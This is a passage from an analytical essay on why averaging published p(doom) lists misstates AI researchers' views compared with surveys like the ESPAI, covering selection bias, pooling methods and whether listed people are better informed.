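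Giving the list and the survey the same ρ assumes that the list is much more selective. If 18,000 of the 20,000 researchers would answer 3.3% and the other 2,000 would answer 70%, the mean would be 10% and σ would be 20 points. For the list to be 23 points too high, about 17 of its 37 people must come from the more worried 2,000, so these researchers must be more than seven times as likely as the others to be listed. For the survey to be 2.5 points too high, they need to be only about 1.4 times as likely as the others to reply.

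If worried researchers were seven times as likely as others to appear on the list and to answer the survey, both averages would be about 23 points too high, and the survey's ρ would be nearly 0.5. A survey is therefore more accurate than a list if it is less selective, not just because it is bigger. The survey very likely seems to have been less selective, since AI Impacts invited people regardless of their views and paid them, while the filters that lead to a place on a list could easily combine to make worried researchers seven or eight times as likely to appear. Even if worried researchers were three times as likely to answer the survey, the ratio Christiano used in his illustration, its average in this imaginary field would be ten points too high, which is a serious error but less than half the list's.

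The sign of ρ could also differ between the list and the survey. It is probably positive for the list, because compilers almost certainly favour worried people. It might be negative for the survey, because researchers in Asia gave higher answers and were somewhat less likely to respond. If ρ were between −0.05 and 0.05, the ESPAI's 14.4% would correspond to a true mean of roughly 12% to 17%.

The maximum possible ρ also depends on the sizes of the sample and the population. In the imaginary field, a list of only worried researchers would be 60 points too high, and its ρ would be only 0.13. A correlation of 0.05 is therefore more than a third of the maximum, though it sounds negligible. If the population were instead the 165,226 authors from whom O'Donovan and colleagues drew their sample, a ρ of 0.05 would make the list 67 points too high, which is impossible if nobody answers more than 70%.

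More basically, the identity assumes the sample is part of the population, but most of the people in Wikipedia's table are not researchers with recent papers at AI conferences. Their figures can raise or lower the mean, and no value of ρ describes the effect. In this table they lower it, because the 11 AI researchers average 49% and the other 26 people average 31%.

Finally, the identity assumes that everyone answers the same question. The figures on a list answer many different questions, so part of the gap between 36% and 14.4% comes from differences in the questions rather than in who answered them.

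### Taking the median instead

The median of Wikipedia's table is much closer to the survey results than the mean is, but it is still the median of a selected group.

In the imaginary field, a list with 17 worried people and 20 unworried ones has a median of 3.3%, which matches the field's median. Replacing two of the unworried people with worried ones raises the list's median to 70%. The median of the real table is also sensitive to small changes in who is included. Under the rules above, nobody in the table is between 27.5% and 50%, so adding eight people at 50% or higher would raise the median from 20% to 50%. A podcast host could add eight such people in a couple of months, even if nobody in the field changed their mind.

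Meng's measure of data quality is specific to means, but the identity also works for shares if everyone at or above a threshold counts as 1 and everyone below it as 0. Selection that raises the share of people who give 10% or more will also tend to raise the median, since the median is the point that half the answers reach. In Wikipedia's table, 28 of the 37 people (76%) are at 10% or more, compared with 41% of respondents to the ESPAI's 100-year question.

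### Pooling by odds

Forecasters often combine probabilities by taking the geometric mean of the odds. They convert each probability into odds, multiply the n odds together, take the nth root, and convert the result back into a probability. If one expert says 10% and another says 1%, the odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 99. Their geometric mean is about 1 to 30, or 3.2%, while the ordinary mean of the two probabilities is 5.5%.

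Forecasters disagree about whether to take the ordinary mean of experts' probabilities or pool them by odds. Ville Satopää and colleagues tested several methods on the answers of 1,300 forecasters to 69 questions about geopolitics, and pooling by odds beat both the mean and the median. It also responds more to very small probabilities. If one expert says 10% and the other says 0.01% instead of 1%, the ordinary mean falls only from 5.5% to about 5%, although the second estimate is a hundred times smaller. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the ordinary mean. That makes sense if you think one of the two experts is right but have no idea which, because the chance is then halfway between 1% and 10%.

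The average of a list misstates expert opinion because of whose opinions are in it, so combining the opinions differently doesn't help. Pooling by odds also fails on Wikipedia's table because it multiplies everyone's odds together, and Andreessen is at exactly 0%. His odds are zero, so the pooled p(doom) of all 37 people is 0%, and it would still be 0% if the other 36 all said 99%.

The pooled figure depends heavily on how we treat Andreessen and Booch, who are both at about 0%. Leaving them out discards the two most confident sceptics for being too sceptical. The other 35 people have a pooled figure of 32%, compared with an ordinary mean of 38%. Giving the two a tiny probability instead means inventing one. If both count as one in a million, the pooled figure is 19%, and if both count as one in a billion, it is 14%.

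The same thing happens at the high end. Yampolskiy's range runs from 99.9% to 99.999999%. The ordinary mean is practically the same whichever end is used, but using the top of his range instead of the midpoint raises the pooled figure for the 35 people from 32% to 39%, so six decimal places in a tweet would affect the result more than most people's whole estimates.

### Reweighting the list

Pollsters often correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups. The same method could be applied to Wikipedia's table, where safety researchers make up 64% of the AI researchers. If they are 5% of the field, their estimates would get 5% of the weight.

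The seven safety researchers average 60%, and the four other AI researchers (Bengio, Duvenaud, Hinton and LeCun) average 30%. Weighting the two groups 5% and 95% gives 31.5%. But those four people then represent 95% of the field, and removing just one of them, Duvenaud, who is at 85%, lowers the result to 14%. Reweighting can't correct the average because the table contains nobody who could represent an ordinary researcher.

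Weighting also does not correct any selection within each group. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that pollsters' standard formula for the precision lost by weighting covers only the extra variability, not the bias that remains. Bengio and Hinton, for example, are famous partly for their warnings about AI, so counting each of them as thousands of researchers would not make their views representative of those researchers.

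### Three separate errors

The average of a list can misstate expert opinion in three ways, each of which has to be corrected separately: the list may include people who don't represent experts, their figures may measure different things, and the figures may date from different years.

Inviting a random sample of researchers, and persuading most of them to answer, would deal with selection bias, but the average would still mislead if each person chose their own definition of doom. Suppose three people all think there is a 60% chance of superintelligence this century, a 50% chance of disaster if it arrives, and a 20% chance that such a disaster kills everyone. One gives the chance of disaster if superintelligence arrives (50%), another the overall chance of disaster (30%), and the third the overall chance of extinction (6%). The mean of their answers is about 29%, which isn't anyone's estimate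 of any of these probabilities. The answers differ only because the definitions do, but a reader who saw just the numbers could think the three people disagreed widely.

A compiler could average only figures for the same outcome and period, but applying that rule strictly would leave almost none. Only two people in Wikipedia's table, one of them Hubinger, clearly have an entry for human extinction with a calendar deadline, and their deadlines are more than 60 years apart.

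Comparing entries by date can mislead even when every figure is correct. The five entries from 2026 (15, Aaronson, Destiny, Hubinger and Irving) have a mean of 19%, while the other 32 have a mean of 39%. The newer entries come from different people, so the lower mean does not show that concern halved. Prominent researchers were sounding increasingly alarmed that year.

The three errors can also cancel out. A list might include too many worried people but use old figures, lower than the ones they would give today. Its average could then be close to the field's current opinion by luck, and nobody would be able to tell.

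A survey largely avoids the second and third errors and reduces the first, so its mean is a more reliable measure of what researchers think, even with a response rate of 15%.

### What a list can show without an average

Lists are good evidence that a named person gave a certain figure on a certain date. They can also refute claims about what all scientists think. Bengio's entry is enough to refute the claim that no serious scientist thinks AI could cause a catastrophe, and LeCun's is enough to refute the claim that all the leading scientists are alarmed. Selection bias doesn't weaken these arguments, because one genuine counterexample is enough however the compilers found it.

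A list can also show that opinions differ enormously. Adding people to a list can widen its range but never narrow it, so the range among everyone with an opinion must be at least as wide. Differences in definition account for only some of the spread in Wikipedia's table. LeCun puts the chance below 0.01% and Yampolskiy puts it above 99.9%, though both seem to have been talking about AI wiping out humanity. But the list can't show how many people are near each end, or whether most of the field is in between.

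A list can include every member of a very small group. Wikipedia's table, for example, includes all three winners of the Turing Award for neural networks. In Meng's formula f is then 1, so the mean of their entries, about 12%, has no selection error as an average for that group. But it still combines three definitions and figures from different years. The entries are 20%, 10–20% and below 0.01%, so printing all three is much more informative than giving the mean.

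Lists are also useful for following individuals. Hendrycks's estimate rose from about 20% to above 80% in two years, a change that an anonymous survey could not show. A journalist with a list could accurately write that prominent people's estimates run from 0% to more than 99%, quote a few people from different parts of that range, and say when each gave their estimate and what they meant by it. The journalist would need a survey to say what AI researchers think on average.

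## Whether the people on the lists are better informed than those surveyed

A defender of p(doom) lists could accept that they misrepresent AI researchers' views but argue that people who have studied the danger can judge it better than the average researcher. Researchers can publish papers on image recognition without having a view on extinction, and only about a tenth of the ESPAI's respondents in 2023 had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Many people on the lists have argued about the subject in public for years. If studying the danger raises people's estimates because the evidence supports higher ones, the gap between lists and surveys reflects expertise and shouldn't be called selection bias.

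Better survey sampling can't answer the argument that people on the lists are better informed, because even a perfectly random sample of people who have barely considered a question shows only what such people say. But the argument fails if the people on the lists were worried before they studied the question, or if lists are a poor way to find people who have studied it.

### Thinking about AI and worrying about it

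The ESPAI gives the defence some support. Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject had a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it only a little. Even if the extra thought caused that whole difference, it would account for only about a quarter of the gap between 5% and the median of about 20% in Wikipedia's table.

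Grace and colleagues also report a much larger difference, which is probably a mistake. In one table, 71% of the 1,113 respondents who had thought more gave an extremely bad outcome a chance above 10%, against 34% of the 621 who had thought less. Another table gives both groups a median of 5% on the same question, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%. The totals don't fit either, because the first table implies that about 1,000 people in the two groups answered above 10%. Only about 1,030 of all 2,704 respondents gave 10% or more, so almost none of the other 970 could have done so.

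Grace and colleagues warn against reading too much into the pattern. They write that thinking about a topic presumably improves people's predictions, but that people may also think about it because they are already concerned.

Suppose that before studying the subject, 200 of 1,000 researchers would put p(doom) at 20% and the other 800 would put it at 2%. Half of the first group and a tenth of the second then study it. Those 180 people are 100 who say 20% and 80 who say 2%, so their median is 20%, while the median of the other 820 is 2%. Studying the subject seems to have raised the median estimate tenfold, although nobody changed their mind.

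### What Field's respondents knew

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) measured what researchers know about AI safety rather than how much they say they have thought about it. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and got 111 responses (about 10%). Two-thirds of the respondents were academics. Few were safety researchers, and most of those came from the Cambridge fellowship programme where Field ran the survey.

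Respondents rated their familiarity with eight terms, four from safety research and four from machine learning. The table gives the share who had never heard of each safety term or had only heard of it.

| Term | Meaning | Unfamiliar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
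| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Having AI pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |

Only 21% of Field's respondents knew well or fairly well what instrumental convergence is, an idea central to many arguments for AI takeover. Field's abstract wrongly gives this figure as the share who had heard of it. The typical researcher may know even less, since Field acknowledges that people already interested in safety may have been more likely to respond.

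Respondents who don't know a term may still understand the idea. About half (51%) agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in advanced AI, which is much of what instrumental convergence means. And 43% were unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimisation", the textbook name for fitting a model to its training data, although most of them presumably do this in their work.

Respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements. Those who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are "generally overstated", but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05). The contrast was sharper for scalable oversight, where only 15% of those familiar with the concept agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

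Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it, but the data are too limited to establish this. The safety researchers' average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, so they apparently come from only seven people. Asked on a scale from 1 to 5 whether they agreed that the risks are overstated, those seven averaged 1.57, while academics averaged 3.27. Seven people who know the vocabulary and firmly reject the statement could account for much of a correlation as weak as −0.23 between familiarity and agreement, even if familiarity made no difference among everyone else.

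People also tend not to learn the vocabulary of a subject they consider worthless. For example, someone who can name a dozen homeopathic remedies is probably more likely than average to trust them, but that isn't evidence that the remedies work.

Field's survey included a small experiment that could, in principle, separate cause from effect. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages and then rated the statements again. Three passages warned about advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the alarming passages had about the same effect as the magazine article. A few minutes' reading is a poor substitute for years of study, so this result doesn't refute the defence. The XPT is a better test because its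 participants argued for months, and neither side changed its views much.

The survey also didn't include a question about p(doom), so it can't show whether the researchers who knew the most would have said 10% or 60%.

### Who foresaw AI's progress

A record of accurate forecasts would be better evidence of expertise than familiarity with terms, but the surveyed researchers don't have a good record on AI's capabilities. In 2023, the ESPAI's respondents thought that 33 of 39 tasks had at least an even chance of being feasible for AI within ten years. Solving a famous open problem in mathematics was one of the other six, and they expected AI to do it 20 years later than writing a bestselling novel. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

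People chosen for their expertise or forecasting skill have also been too slow. The table compares some of their forecasts with what happened.

| Forecasters | Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance | It did |
| XPT experts, 2022 | The same | 8.6% chance | It did |
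| LEAP experts, late 2025 | Best score in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems | 14% | At least 33% |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Longest software task that AI completes with 80% success by the end of 2026, in hours of human work | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| AI Digest respondents, around the start of 2025 | Best score in 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 40% | 40.7% |
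| AI Digest respondents, around the start of 2025 | Best score in 2025 on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks | 62% | 82% |
| AI Digest respondents, around the start of 2025 | Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The XPT results favour the experts, who were the more worried group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to the actual outcomes on the Olympiad and three AI benchmarks, while superforecasters gave 9.7%. An earlier contest run by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt showed a similar pattern. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both groups underestimated progress at first, but by the second year machine-learning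 researchers had become better calibrated, while superforecasters' estimates were still too low.

But the XPT's experts may have been more accurate on AI because they expected fast progress in every technology, which would also explain why they were less accurate on energy. They expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts were also further off than superforecasters on carbon capture.

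The LEAP experts expected the best score on a test of hard programming problems to be 33% at the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The jump was less dramatic than it sounds, because the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them.

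The AI Digest survey comes closest to testing forecasters who share the worries of many people on the lists. Its 421 respondents came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the respondents' median forecasts were close on most of the five benchmarks. But they were forecasting only a year ahead, while the XPT's participants were forecasting about three years ahead. The nearly perfect median on FrontierMath was also partly luck, because forecasts made before OpenAI announced its o3 model were about 30% too low and later ones were about 10% too high.

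Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were slightly less accurate than the rest, though the difference could easily be chance. Epoch AI didn't report a comparison by p(doom), which would have been more useful here.

Some of the listed people have forecast AI progress well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. What the company heads expected within six months mostly took six to 18 months. But AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks four of five settled predictions as wrong, including ones by Hinton, Amodei, Musk and Altman, who are all in Wikipedia's table. All four expected something too soon. The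 ledger chose these five predictions for their loudness, so it has a selection bias of its own and shows little about anyone's general accuracy.

### From benchmarks to extinction

Someone who wrongly expects AI to stay weak will probably set their p(doom) too low. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that human-level AI was too far away to be worth worrying about, a view that looks much less plausible after the progress of 2026.

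But forecasts of slow AI progress explain only part of the low estimates, since even superforecasters who assumed AGI by 2070 put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%. Whether a very capable AI would kill everyone also depends on its goals, whether people could control it, and how governments would respond. Someone can forecast next year's test scores well while knowing little about any of these.

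In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Many of the short-range questions were about energy or weapons, which weakens this evidence. Analyzing the AI questions alone would be more relevant, but they have only four results, too few to rank individual forecasters reliably.

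Even if accuracy on AI progress carried over to estimates of p(doom), it wouldn't support the highest figures on the lists. Todd's best forecasters were company leaders, and six of the seven founders and heads of AI companies in Wikipedia's table give figures below 50%. Most of the figures of 50% or above come from safety researchers and heads of organisations concerned with AI risk.

### Disagreement among people who have studied the subject

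In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) writes that in the 1980s, highly respected analysts of the cold war disagreed so fundamentally about how it was going that Philip Tetlock wondered what the word "expert" meant.

The p(doom) lists raise the same problem. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses PauseAI's page for its range of expert guesses, from 0% for LeCun through about 50% for Hinton and Christiano to almost 100% for Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy. All five have thought about AI for many years, yet at least one of LeCun and Yampolskiy must be very wrong. Long study evidently doesn't guarantee a good estimate, and readers can't tell from the list whose estimates are good.

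The average forecast of a divided group can still be accurate. In the XPT, the median forecast was more accurate than a typical participant's by about one standard deviation, because some individual errors cancelled out. On AI progress, however, most people erred in the same direction, and averaging can't remove an error that most people share. Field found that respondents tended to see future AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. If compilers include more people from the second group, a list's average will mostly reflect how many of each they found.

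The defence also doesn't fit the actual lists well. Only 11 of the 39 people in Wikipedia's table are mainly AI researchers. Some of the others may have studied AI risk more carefully than most researchers have, but the compilers didn't check whether they had, and would have listed a famous person's offhand guess too.

### Choosing informed people by a rule

Someone who defends the lists because the people on them are better informed should want a survey of informed people. Unlike a list, such a survey would set a written rule for who counts as informed before its organisers saw anyone's p(doom), then invite everyone who met the rule or a random sample of them.

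The estimate depends heavily on the rule used to decide who is better informed. Conference authors who say they have thought a lot about the subject have a median of 9%. Leaders at the Summit on Existential Security had a median of 25%, but their question also covered causes other than AI. The XPT's AI experts had a median of 3% for extinction alone. All three groups could claim to be better informed than the typical researcher, and all three medians are below the 36% mean of Wikipedia's table.

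A rule that counts people as informed if they work at safety organisations would mostly select people who were worried enough to take the job. A rule based on citations would select people who know how to build AI but may never have considered whether it could kill people. A fairer rule might cover everyone who has published a detailed argument about catastrophic risk from AI, including those who argue that the risk is negligible. Another could test people on the main arguments from both sides and count only those who can explain them. Testing only the vocabulary of AI safety would exclude too many informed sceptics.

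AI Impacts could try a version of this with little extra work by adding a short test to the next ESPAI. About a fifth of Field's sample knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. If the same share of 2,778 respondents passed the test, researchers could compare more than 500 informed people with the rest. Surveying the same people again a few years later would show whether those who had studied the subject in the meantime had become more worried, or had been more worried from the start.
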